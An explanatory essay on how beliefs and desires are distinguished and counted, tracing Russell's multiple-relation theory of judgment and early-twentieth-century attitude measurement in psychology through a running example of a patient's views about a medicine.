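# Propositional attitudes and the psychologist's attitude: telling beliefs and desires apart in people and machines

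## Two meanings of "attitude", and what it takes to tell two attitudes apart

In psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation of something on a scale from unfavourable to favourable, such as liking a politician or disapproving of a law. In philosophy, a propositional attitude is a mental state such as believing, wanting, hoping or fearing that something is so. Its object is a complete claim that can be true or false, rather than a thing to be evaluated.

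A claim carries more information than a name and a rating, so the philosopher's notion of an attitude might be able to replace the psychologist's. Whether it can depends on when two people, or one person on two occasions, have the same belief, and that is harder to settle than it looks. The question has recently become practical too, because researchers now try to find out what AI systems believe and want, and they need to be able to tell one belief or desire from another.

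A made-up case makes the differences easier to see. Mara takes a medicine called Zelin. The white tablet in her cabinet is Zelin too, though Mara may not know it. Any of these could be true of her at one time or another:

- Mara likes Zelin.
- Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash.
- Mara believes that Zelin causes a rash.
- Mara wants her rash to go.

Liking Zelin is an attitude in the psychologist's sense. The two beliefs and the want are propositional attitudes.

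### Favour and disfavour

Psychologists have produced hundreds of definitions of "attitude", according to Albarracin (2021), who picks out Eagly and Chaiken's from 1993 as perhaps the most conventional. It defines an attitude as a psychological tendency that a person expresses by evaluating some entity more or less favourably. The entity, which psychologists call the attitude object, can be a person, a product, a policy or an idea. Eagly and Chaiken separate the inner tendency from the responses that express it. If Mara recommends Zelin to a friend and ticks a box marked "satisfied", those are both responses, and her attitude is whatever in her lies behind them.

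Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude more simply, as someone's general evaluation of a target. "General" means that the attitude is an overall verdict, whatever mixture of thoughts, feelings and memories went into it. The verdict may be positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and weak or strong. They illustrate strength with two positive attitudes, one toward a woman called Susan and the other toward a policy of weekend community service. The attitude toward Susan is stronger and more extreme. It rests on many associations, most of them good and some of them from direct dealings with her, while the attitude toward the policy rests on a few weaker associations, some positive and some negative.

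Mara may like Zelin partly because she believes it prevents a rash, but that belief is not itself an attitude in this sense. In their review of British studies, *Mental health nurses' measured attitudes to people and practice*, Dickens, Schoultz and Hallett (2022) treated an attitude as an evaluation of its target, and a belief as agreement or disagreement that a proposition is factually correct. A nurse can agree that restraint is common on her ward without being for or against its use.

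Writers don't always observe that boundary. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on belief, social psychologists have often written "attitude" where other cognitive scientists would write "belief", so a paper on attitude change may be about beliefs. It is safer to call the evaluative notion the "attitude construct" and keep "propositional attitude" for the other.

### Believing that, wanting that

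The standard form for reporting a propositional attitude is "S A that P" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006), where S is the person, A the attitude, and P a sentence expressing a proposition. In "Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash", the person is Mara, the attitude is believing, and the proposition is that Zelin prevents a rash. A proposition is distinct from the sentence that expresses it, since "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and some would rather do without them, but the form separates the kind of state, such as belief, desire or fear, from its content, which is what the person believes, desires or fears.

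Attitudes that have content support inferences that other attitudes don't. Suppose that Mara believes everything her doctor says, and her doctor says that Zelin causes a rash. Then Mara believes that Zelin causes a rash, and if Zelin does cause one, her belief is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* works through inferences of this pattern, using Galileo instead of a doctor. They seem to require a single item that one person can say, another can believe, and the facts can make true. "Mara likes Zelin" doesn't support such inferences. Her liking may be sensible or foolish, but it can't be true or false.

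On the common functionalist view, a state is a belief because of its role. Evidence tends to produce beliefs, people use them as premises in further reasoning, and a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true. Desire is more contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire that p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring about p. Dennis Stampe objected with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault. Nerves then dispose him to serve that way, though he does not want to double-fault.

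Other theorists hold that to desire that p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p. Still others hold that to desire that p is to believe that p is good, which would make desire a kind of belief. David Lewis argued that a version of this idea leads to inconsistencies within a familiar form of decision theory, and several philosophers have since looked for formulations that escape his argument.

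### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, whereas the world has to change to match a desire. If Mara still has a rash, she makes a mistake by believing it has gone, but not by wanting it gone.

This is a metaphor, and philosophers dispute how to explain it. *A State of Besire* (2021) summarises Michael Smith's proposal as a causal one. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to persist. When Mara sees the rash on her arm, she stops believing that it has gone but still wants it gone.

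Smith's test depends on what a belief "tends" to do when the evidence is against it. People with Cotard delusion may go on maintaining that they are dead despite overwhelming evidence, so by this test their state looks less like a belief than it sounds. Some philosophers accept that result and think delusions are closer to imagining. A normative reading of direction of fit fits the case better, because a false belief can be defective whether or not the person gives it up.

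The post *direction of fit* on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research) describes a robot that brought an expectation to each handshake, with a single parameter controlling how far it revised that expectation. At a low setting the robot did not revise it and its handshake was forceful, while at a high setting it revised it completely and its handshake was weak. The same expectation therefore behaves rather like a desire at the low setting and rather like a belief at the high one, which illustrates why content alone does not determine whether an attitude is a belief or a desire.

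### What lasts, and what comes in degrees

Nobody has all their beliefs in mind at once. While Mara is doing her taxes, she still believes that Zelin prevents a rash. Philosophers call such a belief standing, or dispositional. It becomes occurrent when she thinks of it, say as she reaches for the packet. Desires can also be standing or occurrent.

The psychologist's notion of attitude allows for something similar. According to Tormala and Rucker, attitude researchers generally think that people can store evaluations in memory and retrieve them later, though some think people construct them anew each time. Persistence therefore does not distinguish the two notions of attitude.

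Putting a number on an attitude does not show which kind it is either. Philosophers often represent confidence as a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Mara can be 0.95 confident that Zelin prevents a rash and still be lukewarm about Zelin, perhaps because it makes her drowsy. She can also love it while being only half sure that it does anything. Her wish to be rid of the rash also has a strength, and it may be stronger or weaker than her wish to stay awake. An answer of six out of seven on a questionnaire does not by itself show which of these quantities the respondent had in mind.

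### Counting attitudes

To individuate attitudes is to say when there is one attitude and when there are two. Many cases are easy. Believing that the medicine Zelin prevents a rash and believing that it causes one are different beliefs, because the same kind of state has different content in each case.

The difference shows up in what Mara does. Jerry Fodor, who did the most to develop the view that beliefs are representations in the head, offered this generalisation. Someone who wants P, believes that P will not come about unless Q, and believes that she can bring about Q will, all else being equal, try to bring about Q. Mara wants her rash to go. If she believes that it will not go unless she stops taking Zelin, she will try to stop. If she instead believes that it will not go unless she keeps taking Zelin, she will try to carry on, though her desire is the same.

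The content can also stay the same while the kind of attitude varies. Mara fears that Zelin causes a rash, her doctor believes that it does, and a rival manufacturer hopes that it does. All three have attitudes toward the same proposition, but we would expect them to behave differently.

Suppose Mara and her doctor both believe that Zelin prevents a rash. The phrase "the same belief" is ambiguous here. They believe the same thing, but Mara's believing it is a state of Mara, and it could end tomorrow while the doctor's continued. Even one person may have several redundant copies of a belief, each with different associations, on the fragmented models of memory described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. These copies are one belief when counted by content but several when counted by vehicle, the philosopher's word for the physical or computational item that carries a content.

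Counting by vehicle can also give too few attitudes. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody could plausibly store all of these beliefs. The usual reply is that people believe most of them only tacitly, meaning that they could quickly derive them from something they do store. Quickness is a matter of degree, so this reply sets no sharp limit on what counts as a tacit belief.

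### The replacement proposal

The proposal is to restate everything psychologists say with the attitude construct in terms of beliefs and desires with propositional content. An account of what Mara believes about Zelin and what she wants would then replace "Mara likes Zelin."

A rating of how much someone likes a drug leaves out their reasons. Two patients may like Zelin equally, one because she believes it prevents a rash and the other because he believes it helps him sleep. If both are told that Zelin does nothing for rashes, only the first has a reason to stop taking it. We couldn't tell which patient that would be from their earlier ratings, because they were identical.

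It is less clear that the replacement fully captures liking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "Ibram likes chocolate ice cream" as a possible example of an objectual attitude, a state directed at a thing rather than a proposition. Some philosophers and linguists try to supply the missing clause, reading "Jack fears Jill" as something like "Jack fears that Jill will hurt him", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* acknowledges that such readings are controversial. In Mara's case there are too many clauses to choose from: that Zelin exists, that she takes it, that it works.

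Another difficulty is that people often forget much of the information behind an attitude once they have formed it, so Mara may go on liking Zelin after she has lost the beliefs that first made her like it. A defender of the replacement can answer that she still believes that Zelin is good, or still wants to have it in the house. This answer may work, or it may only rename the attitude it was supposed to replace.

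Even if liking can be dealt with, the proposal still inherits from the philosophy of belief the problem of what makes two contents the same. Suppose Mara believes that Zelin prevents a rash, and the white tablet in her cabinet is Zelin, but she has no idea what the tablet is. She won't say that the tablet prevents a rash, and when she has a rash coming on, she will walk to the pharmacy instead of taking it. This is a good reason to count the belief that Zelin prevents a rash and the belief that the tablet does as two beliefs, even though both are about the same medicine.

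Philosophers call such examples Frege cases, after the logician Gottlob Frege. They rely on the substitution test, in which we replace one name in a belief report with another name for the same thing and ask whether the report stays true. Frege thought it might not, and concluded that contents involve ways of thinking about things. Some philosophers deny that the replacement ever makes the report false. A psychologist meets a milder form of the problem, since one can also ask whether Mara likes the white tablet, but the psychologist can print "Zelin" on the questionnaire and measure her response to that name. Someone who wants to predict Mara's behaviour from the contents of her beliefs must also work out how she thinks of the tablet.

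If two beliefs about the same things can differ in content, we need a rule for when their contents are the same. Under one well-known coarse-grained rule, two beliefs have the same content whenever they would be true in the same possible circumstances. This has the seemingly absurd result that the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 has the same content as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, because both are true in every circumstance.

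The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the opposite danger with Ani and Sanjay, who both believe that salmon are fish, although Ani also thinks that whales are fish and Sanjay does not. If her view of whales changes what she believes about salmon, hardly any two people ever believe quite the same thing. Mara knows no chemistry, while her doctor knows how Zelin works. On that view, a survey that records both as believing that Zelin prevents a rash would be counting two different beliefs as one.

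## 1903 to 1918: Russell on beliefs that relate several things

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often credit the British philosopher Bertrand Russell with the term "propositional attitude". But in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) said that propositions are "nothing", and that he would rather not call believing and wishing "attitudes" because that was a psychological term. He had believed in propositions at first, but gave them up because of the problem of false beliefs. The theory he replaced them with shows what a belief can capture that a rating can't.

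### One belief, one proposition

In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Russell held that a belief relates a person to a single thing, a proposition. If Maggie believes that Lyra loves Will, she is related to the proposition that Lyra loves Will. Alford-Duguid and Amijee explain in *Russell on Propositions* that this proposition was a complex out in the world, made up of Lyra herself, Will himself and the relation of loving, rather than a sentence or something in Maggie's head. Russell wrote to Frege in 1904 that Mont Blanc, "in spite of all its snowfields", is itself part of what we assert when we state its height.

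On this view a true proposition just is a fact. This works well for true propositions, but Maggie can also believe that Lyra loves Will when Lyra doesn't. There still has to be a proposition for Maggie to believe, with the same parts as before, but loving no longer joins Lyra to Will, and it is hard to see what else holds the parts together. Russell seemed to need false facts. In 1903 he treated truth as a simple property that some propositions have and others lack, which left the unity of false propositions unexplained.

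Russell had also found a paradox about propositions. For any class of propositions, there is also the proposition that every member of the class is true. If different classes always yield different propositions, there are at least as many propositions as classes of propositions. But Georg Cantor had proved that any collection has more subclasses than members (three things have eight subclasses, for example). One way out is to deny that propositions are things that can form classes. Alford-Duguid and Amijee think it is far from clear which of Russell's reasons mattered most to him.

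Russell's published argument against giving every judgment a single object was based on false judgments. His example in *Philosophical Essays* (1910) was the judgment that Charles I died in his bed. If this judgment has a single object, the world contains a falsehood that would be there even if nobody had ever made a mistake, which Russell found almost incredible. He also rejected giving single objects only to true judgments, because true and false judgments would then differ intrinsically, and we could find out how Charles I died by examining our own judgment.

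### Othello's belief

Russell's solution, the multiple-relation theory of judgment, was to deny that there is any one thing that a believer believes. His best-known example comes from *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Othello believes, falsely, that Desdemona loves Cassio. There is no such thing as Desdemona's love for Cassio, so his belief can't be a relation to it. But there are Desdemona, Cassio and loving, and Russell took the belief to be a relation with four terms: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio.

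Relations with more than two terms are common. Being between, for example, requires three, as when York is between London and Edinburgh. Believing works the same way. When Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, a single instance of believing relates Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio all at once, rather than relating Othello to each of the other three separately. If we write B for believing, the 1903 theory gives Othello's belief the form B(Othello, p), where p is a proposition, and the new theory gives it the form B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

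Russell compared the structure to brickwork. In Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio, believing is the cement, and loving is one of the bricks. The belief is true if there is a second structure, made only of Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in which loving is the cement, and false if there isn't. So Othello can be wrong without there being a false fact for him to believe.

### What a relation adds to a rating

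Suppose a psychologist asks Iago, who sets out to ruin Othello, to give Othello, Desdemona and Cassio a numerical rating each. That gives three numbers. Iago also has views about who loves whom. Leaving out self-love, there are six ordered pairs, since Desdemona could love Cassio without his loving her. In each pair, the first person may or may not love the second, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of love among the three people. With ten people, there would be ten ratings and ninety ordered pairs.

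Three ratings on a seven-point scale can come out in 343 ways, which is more than the 64 patterns Iago could believe in, so ratings don't simply carry less information. But none of the 343 represents Desdemona as loving Cassio, and Iago could give all three people the lowest mark whichever pattern he believed in.

A psychologist could also ask Iago and Othello to rate "Desdemona's love for Cassio", since almost anything can be an attitude object. But Othello would give it the lowest rating both before and after Iago speaks to him, so his ratings would not show that Iago has changed whether he thinks the love is real. Recording who likes whom, as the psychologist Fritz Heider later did with his triads, restores some of the missing structure, but only for liking and similar relations.

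Likewise, if Mara believes that her medicine, Zelin, prevents the rash, her belief relates her to Zelin, preventing and the rash. If she believes that Zelin causes the rash, causing takes the place of preventing. She might rate Zelin and the rash the same either way, because she may dislike Zelin for making her drowsy even if she thinks it works. The order also matters, because believing that scratching causes the rash gives her a reason to think gloves would prevent it, while believing that the rash makes her scratch does not.

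In *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes*, Morton describes Toby, who is afraid of a small spider on the floor. This fear relates Toby to one object and explains his nervous glances, but it doesn't explain why he is putting on his hat and holding it down with both hands. To explain that, we need to know that he is afraid the spider will land on his head. Morton suggests that our talk of propositional attitudes could have grown out of simpler relations between people, objects and the features of those objects that people keep track of.

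Russell thought that desire had exactly the same logical form as belief, so a desire can also relate several things. One of his examples is a person who wants a second person to promote a third person's marriage to a fourth. This matters for the proposal to replace the attitude construct, which has to cover desires as well as beliefs. Russell also complained that the pragmatists William James and John Dewey treated the object of belief as a single thing, such as God or Homer. Many judgments don't fit that picture, and if Homer never existed, believing in him can't be a relation to him.

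### Keeping the parts in order

Othello might instead have believed that Cassio loves Desdemona, which is a different belief with the same four terms. Someone who accepts propositions can say that the two beliefs have different propositions as their objects. Russell had replaced the proposition with its separate parts, so he had to explain the difference another way. Griffin, in *Wittgenstein's criticism of Russell's theory of judgment*, calls this the narrow direction problem. He distinguishes it from the wide direction problem, which is to explain why Othello can't believe nonsense such as "loves Desdemona Cassio".

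In 1910 Russell answered the narrow problem by saying that loving comes before Othello's mind with a direction, as going from Desdemona to Cassio. G. F. Stout objected that loving is only one of the things that this belief relates, and that a relation has a direction from one thing to another only when it is actually relating them. In 1912 Russell said instead that believing, the relation that joins these things, also puts them in order. He became dissatisfied with that as well, because the terms of the belief are the real Desdemona and the real Cassio, and Othello can't arrange them by believing something.

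His last attempt was in *Theory of Knowledge*, a manuscript he wrote in 1913 and never finished. There he described a complex in which loving is the relating relation, Desdemona has the first position and Cassio has the second. "Desdemona has the first position in the complex" needs no further ordering, because swapping Desdemona and the complex makes no sense. For the wide problem he added a fifth term to the belief, the logical form "something has some relation to something". This was supposed to rule out the jumble, because there is no logical form in which one person relates another person to loving.

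This is ingenious, but it makes a simple belief look complicated. Othello now seems to need linked thoughts that there is a certain complex, that Desdemona comes first in it, and that Cassio comes second. According to Griffin, Russell stopped the manuscript where he did because he ran into problems with compound propositions.

### Wittgenstein's objection

In January 1913 Ludwig Wittgenstein, then Russell's student, wrote to him that if we treat "Mortality" as a name, like "Socrates", nothing stops us from swapping the two to get "Mortality is Socrates". In May he objected to Russell's new manuscript in person. Russell told Lady Ottoline Morrell that he couldn't understand the objection but felt in his bones that Wittgenstein "must be right".

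Wittgenstein stated it exactly in a letter in June. Suppose A judges that a has the relation R to b. Wittgenstein thought a correct analysis of this judgment must let us infer, with no other premise, that either a has R to b or it doesn't.

"Either a has R to b or it doesn't" is a tautology, and so follows from anything, only if "a has R to b" makes sense. OUPblog quotes Wittgenstein's example of a judgment that doesn't make sense, "this table penholders the book". "Either this table penholders the book or it doesn't" is nonsense too. So Wittgenstein was asking for an account of judging that guarantees, without added premises, that whatever anyone judges makes sense. Russell's list of terms doesn't guarantee this, even with the logical form included, unless we add that a and b are individuals and that R is the sort of relation individuals can have.

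Griffin, building on work by Stephen Sommerville, argues that Russell couldn't simply add this because the additions would be further judgments, about which kinds of thing can go together. Russell's theory of types, his system for ruling out paradoxes and nonsense, defines these higher-order judgments in terms of simple ones, so he couldn't use them to explain the simple ones. He also couldn't allow belief in nonsense, because he wanted to reconstruct talk of propositions from facts about belief, and nonsensical beliefs would have given him nonsensical propositions.

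Historians no longer agree about this reading. Stevens argues in *Re-examining Russell's Paralysis* that it misinterprets type theory, and OUPblog describes the old consensus as shattered. Russell's own words don't settle the question because, according to *Wrinch nonsense and the multiple relation theory of judgment*, he never discussed the nonsense problem explicitly. The attack's effect on him is clearer, since he told Morrell in June 1913 that it had made a large part of his book impossible "for years to come probably", and he abandoned the book.

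In 1918 Russell still denied that belief relates a person to a proposition, but he called his earlier theory "a little unduly simple". It had treated loving as one more object, like Desdemona and Cassio. He now thought that "loves" must function as a verb in Othello's belief, so that it seems to relate Desdemona to Cassio even though it doesn't. He presented this as a puzzle and did not claim to have solved it. He also concluded that beliefs in propositions of different forms must themselves differ in form, so that the apparent sameness of believing is "more or less illusory", which, if true, would make it hard to treat belief as one kind of state.

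### Predicating as something people do

Michael Jubien revived Russell's approach in 2001, and Crawford (2014), in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*, tested the revival on a short argument. Its premises are that Hillary thinks all dogs bark and that Bill shares all her beliefs, and its conclusion is that Bill thinks all dogs bark. If beliefs are relations to propositions, the conclusion clearly follows because Hillary and Bill believe the same proposition. Without propositions, we might take the second premise to mean that Bill has a belief relating him to the same things that Hillary's belief relates her to. But that could be true if Bill believed only that all barkers are dogs, since that belief has the same parts in a different order.

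Jubien was aware of this and required Bill to stand in the belief relation in the same "specific way" as Hillary. Crawford replies that ways don't appear in the other two lines of the argument, so the conclusion still doesn't formally follow. He repairs the argument by adding acts of predicating. To predicate something of a thing is, roughly, to take the thing to be that way, and taking dogs to be barkers is a different type of act from taking barkers to be dogs. Hillary and Bill then perform the same type of act.

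Soames develops a similar idea in more detail in *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*. Whenever someone sees or thinks of an object as red, they predicate redness of it, and this predicating is an event. The proposition that the object is red is the *type* to which all such events belong. It represents the object as red only because anyone who produced an event of that type would represent the object as red. Predicating needn't be deliberate or amount to belief. Someone who sees a white poster under red light may predicate redness of it while knowing that it isn't red. To judge that it is red, she has to endorse the predication, and to believe that it is red is to judge so or be disposed to.

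This deals well with the problem Russell started from. Othello really does predicate loving of Desdemona and Cassio, in that order, whatever Desdemona feels, so no false fact is required. It is less clear that this account deals with nonsense. Presumably nobody can predicate Cassio of anything, but saying so comes close to restating what Wittgenstein wanted explained. Alford-Duguid and Amijee raise a related difficulty for Russell, which is how a thinker acquainted with the parts of a judgment knows what to do with them.

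The repair brings propositions back, as Soames openly says. Crawford thinks whether it does depends on what "proposition" means. An act type may well be a proposition if a proposition is whatever people share when they believe the same thing, but not if it is an entity that represents the world independently of anyone's thinking.

This is a small concession for the replacement proposal. The proposal needs something that Mara and her doctor can both believe and that keeps Zelin, preventing and the rash in order, and an act type meets both requirements. Russell might still have objected, since Soames's account appeals to conceivable events as well as actual ones, and a type of thought that nobody has ever had sounds rather shadowy.

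The repair doesn't obviously solve a further problem. On the multiple-relation theory, two people have the same belief when believing relates them to the same things in the same order. Mara's belief about Zelin and the matching belief about the white tablet would then be the same belief, since the tablet is Zelin.

In 1905 Russell argued that the description "the author of *Waverley*" doesn't contribute the man Scott to a proposition, which is why George IV could wonder whether Scott was the author of *Waverley* without wondering whether Scott was Scott. The same analysis can be applied to "the white tablet in the cabinet", but not to two plain names for the same drug, say "Zelin" and "Ostrel", unless they are disguised descriptions. Just calling believing an act doesn't help with these names either, since we would then have to say whether predicating something of Zelin and predicating it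 of Ostrel are acts of the same type.

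## 1918 to 1979: Psychology measures attitudes toward single objects

In 1918, Russell declined to call believing an "attitude" because the word belonged to psychology. That same year, the sociologists W. I. Thomas and Florian Znaniecki argued that social psychology should be the study of attitudes. In their book on Polish peasants, they defined an attitude as a person's state of mind toward a "value", meaning an object that members of a social group recognise and may act on. For example, love of money, hatred of foreigners and respect for a scientific doctrine are attitudes whose values are money, foreigners and the doctrine.

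Gordon Allport (1935), in a handbook chapter also called *Attitudes*, credited Thomas and Znaniecki with making the concept a permanent part of sociology. He called it probably the "most distinctive and indispensable concept" in American social psychology. It belonged to no school, it left open how much of behaviour came from instinct and how much from habit, and it applied to cultures as well as individuals. Those are good reasons for a word to catch on, but they would also apply to a vague word. Allport quoted William McDougall's complaint that writers were using it for almost every kind of opinion and belief, and for courage, obstinacy, generosity and humility.

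Allport listed more than a dozen definitions and found that all of them treated an attitude as a readiness to respond. This doesn't separate likings from beliefs, since both can make someone ready to respond. Murphy and Murphy (1931), in *Experimental Social Psychology*, noticed how easily people mix up the two in ordinary speech. Someone who asks "Do you believe in prohibition?" usually wants to know whether you would like alcohol banned, not whether you think the ban exists.

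### One number for one object

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone made the concept much narrower in practice. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), he used "attitude" for everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, including convictions and fears, and admitted that no single number could describe all of it. No single number can describe a table either, but we can still measure its height or cost. Thurstone likewise chose one aspect of an attitude that people can have more or less of, such as how far they favour restricting alcohol, and represented it as a line. For measurement, he treated a person's attitude as a point on that line, or in practice a short stretch of it.

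Thomas's *Attitude Theory* (1978), an introduction for physical scientists and engineers, explains how the method locates a person on the line. The psychologist collects many statements about the attitude object and asks judges to sort them into eleven categories by how favourable each one is. A statement's scale value is its average placement. People then say which statements they agree with, and each person's score is the average scale value of the statements they accept.

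Suppose the judges give "Zelin prevents rashes" a value of 9 and "Zelin makes people drowsy" a value of 4. Mara accepts both and nothing else, so her score is 6.5. Another patient accepts only "Zelin works quickly", with a value of 7, and "Zelin is reasonably priced", with a value of 6. He also scores 6.5. According to the scale, they have the same attitude, though they accepted none of the same statements.

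Thurstone's method starts with propositions that people accept or reject, but he intended the scoring to discard everything about them except how favourable they are. He said that he was not primarily interested in the "cognitive content" of opinions. If a man says that America made a mistake in entering the war against Germany, Thurstone took the remark as a symbol of a pro-German attitude. He would have left out the claim that prohibition has increased the use of tobacco, because although it is a belief about prohibition, it doesn't show how far the speaker favours restricting alcohol.

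Later methods did much the same with less work. Rensis Likert dropped the panel of judges. In his method, the psychologist marks each statement as favourable (+1) or unfavourable (−1), and people rate how far they agree with it on a five-point scale. A person's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the statement's mark. Charles Osgood's semantic differential uses no statements. People see the name of the object above pairs of adjectives such as "good" and "bad", and mark a point between the two adjectives in each pair. As Thomas points out, psychologists often defined attitudes as having components of feeling, belief and behaviour, but they always measured mainly the feeling.

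Thurstone later wrote that his paper met "a storm of criticism and controversy", in a passage reprinted in *L.L. Thurstone and Controversy*. Critics assumed that attitudes could not, by definition, be measured. The people who wrote to him mostly wanted scales for particular issues and had little interest in the theory, and he eventually stopped making scales.

### Hotels, restaurants and cheating students

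Thurstone had warned in 1928 that he was not trying to predict what people would do. Most psychologists nevertheless assumed that attitudes guide behaviour, and the sociologist Richard LaPiere set out to show that what people say and what they do can differ. In 1931, according to Fetter-Vorm's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (2017), he began touring the United States with two Chinese students, at a time when anti-Chinese feeling was widespread. Without telling his companions, LaPiere kept notes on how hotels and restaurants treated the group.

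*From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) reports that LaPiere's party visited 250 establishments and only one refused to serve them. LaPiere then wrote to the same establishments asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not. LaPiere published the study in 1934, and psychologists have cited it ever since as evidence that attitudes don't predict behaviour.

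It is rather poor evidence for that, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had served the couple. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so he took the gap he found to be between people's real attitudes and their questionnaire answers.

LaPiere's letter asked whether the establishment would accept Chinese guests, not how the respondent rated the Chinese. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) therefore classifies the answers as statements of intention. An intention to turn Chinese guests away has propositional content, but it still failed to predict whether staff would do so. So LaPiere's result isn't evidence that beliefs and intentions predict behaviour better than ratings do.

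Stephen Corey's 1937 study is a better example of a rating that failed. He measured college students' attitudes toward cheating with a reliable scale, and then let them mark their own tests during the semester, so that he could see who cheated. The correlation between attitude and cheating was .02. (A correlation of 0 means that there is no linear relationship between two measures, and a correlation of 1 means that either can be predicted perfectly from the other.)

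In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 such studies. The correlation between attitude and behaviour averaged about .15 and rarely exceeded .30. Even at .30, attitudes account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour (.30 squared). Wicker concluded that there was little evidence for "stable, underlying attitudes within the individual" that influence both what people say and what they do. Ajzen and colleagues read this as, in effect, a call to abandon the attitude construct, which Allport had called indispensable in 1935.

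Larger reviews have since found stronger correlations between attitudes and behaviour. In 1995, Kraus found an average correlation of .38 across 88 studies, and *Which behaviors do attitudes predict* (2005), which covered 797 studies, put it at .41 for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure. These correlations are strong enough to defend the construct against Wicker's criticism, though they leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

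Thurstone had anticipated the problem in 1931, when he wrote that two men might be equally favourable toward something and yet act in quite different ways. Their actions would be alike only in being about equally favourable. One man who likes the church may give it money while another organises the picnic, and we can't predict which will do which from how much each of them likes the church.

### Fishbein's sum

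Martin Fishbein's model of attitudes, from the 1960s, goes some way toward explaining where the number comes from. On this model, people have beliefs about what an action will lead to, and they evaluate each of those outcomes as good or bad. To get the attitude, multiply the strength of each belief by the evaluation of its outcome and add up the results:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Here A is the attitude, each b is the strength of a belief, and each e is the evaluation of the outcome that the belief is about. Suppose we measure b from 0 to 1, as a degree of confidence, and e from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). Mara's attitude to taking Zelin might then work out like this:

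| Mara's belief | b | e | b × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking Zelin will prevent a rash | 0.95 | +3 | +2.85 |
| Taking Zelin will make her drowsy | 0.80 | −2 | −1.60 |
| Taking Zelin will leave her short of money | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | +0.75 |

The patient who likes Zelin because he thinks it helps him sleep has only that one relevant belief. He is 0.75 confident of it and evaluates the outcome at +1, so his attitude is also +0.75. If both of them are told that Zelin does nothing for rashes and Mara is convinced, her confidence in her first belief drops to 0 and her attitude falls to −2.10, while his attitude stays at +0.75.

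The inputs to this sum already have propositional content. To get the sign right, we have to know that the outcome Mara evaluates is *preventing* a rash. If we recorded only that she connects Zelin with rashes and thinks rashes are very bad, we would multiply 0.95 by −3 and get −2.85 whether she thought Zelin caused rashes or prevented them, which is the wrong answer if she thinks it prevents them. The formula needs the relation between Zelin and the rash, but the total doesn't show it.

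Fishbein and Icek Ajzen later built this sum into the theory of reasoned action, which adds social pressure. The inputs for social pressure are even more obviously propositional. Mara may believe that her doctor wants her to take Zelin, which is a belief about somebody else's desire. The theory multiplies the strength of that belief by how much she wants to comply with her doctor, and does the same for everyone else whose opinion she cares about. Armitage and Christian cite a review by Sheppard and colleagues in which attitude and social pressure together had an average multiple correlation of .66 with people's intentions, and intentions correlated with behaviour at .53.

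This looks a lot like the replacement proposal, in which beliefs and desires do the explaining and the attitude construct summarizes them. But the e's are evaluations, so the formula explains Mara's attitude to taking Zelin partly by her attitude to preventing a rash. We could explain that attitude by another sum, perhaps over what she believes rashes lead to, but the process has to stop somewhere. A defender of the replacement could say that an evaluation of +3 is just a strong desire not to have a rash. Whether that's right depends on what desires are, which is disputed, and the formula doesn't settle it.

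The sum also requires us to count beliefs. Suppose Mara believes that Zelin will prevent a rash and that it will keep her skin free of rashes. If these are two beliefs, each adding 2.85, her attitude is +3.60. If they are one belief in different words, it is +0.75. In practice, psychologists count only "salient" beliefs, the few that come to mind at a given time, and find them by asking people. This only partly avoids the problem. Armitage and Christian noted in 2003 that very little research had addressed how to elicit salient beliefs, and described a study by Sutton and colleagues in which the wording of the question affected what kinds of beliefs people gave. They also said that researchers more commonly skip the beliefs and ask for an overall rating.

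### Matching the question to the action

Ajzen and Fishbein had a simpler explanation for Wicker's figures. Researchers had been asking about one thing and trying to predict another. For example, they asked white Americans about their attitudes toward black people in general, then observed whether the respondents would agree to be photographed with a black person of the opposite sex.

According to Ajzen and Fishbein, a behaviour has four elements: an action, its target, its context and its time. For example, Mara takes (action) a Zelin tablet (target) at home (context) tonight (time). They argue that measures of attitude and behaviour should specify the same elements at the same level of generality, so a researcher who doesn't care where Mara takes the tablet should leave the context open in both. Their review of existing research, *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), found strong relations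 between attitudes and behaviour only where at least the target and the action corresponded closely in the two measures.

The best evidence comes from eight studies that varied how closely the measured attitude matched the behaviour while holding other things constant. When Kraus combined them, attitudes toward a behaviour correlated with that behaviour at .54, while general attitudes toward the object correlated with it at only .13.

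A general attitude can also predict behaviour well, provided that the behaviour is equally general. Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. General attitudes toward religion typically predicted any single behaviour poorly, but their correlations with the total across all 100 ranged from .61 to .71.

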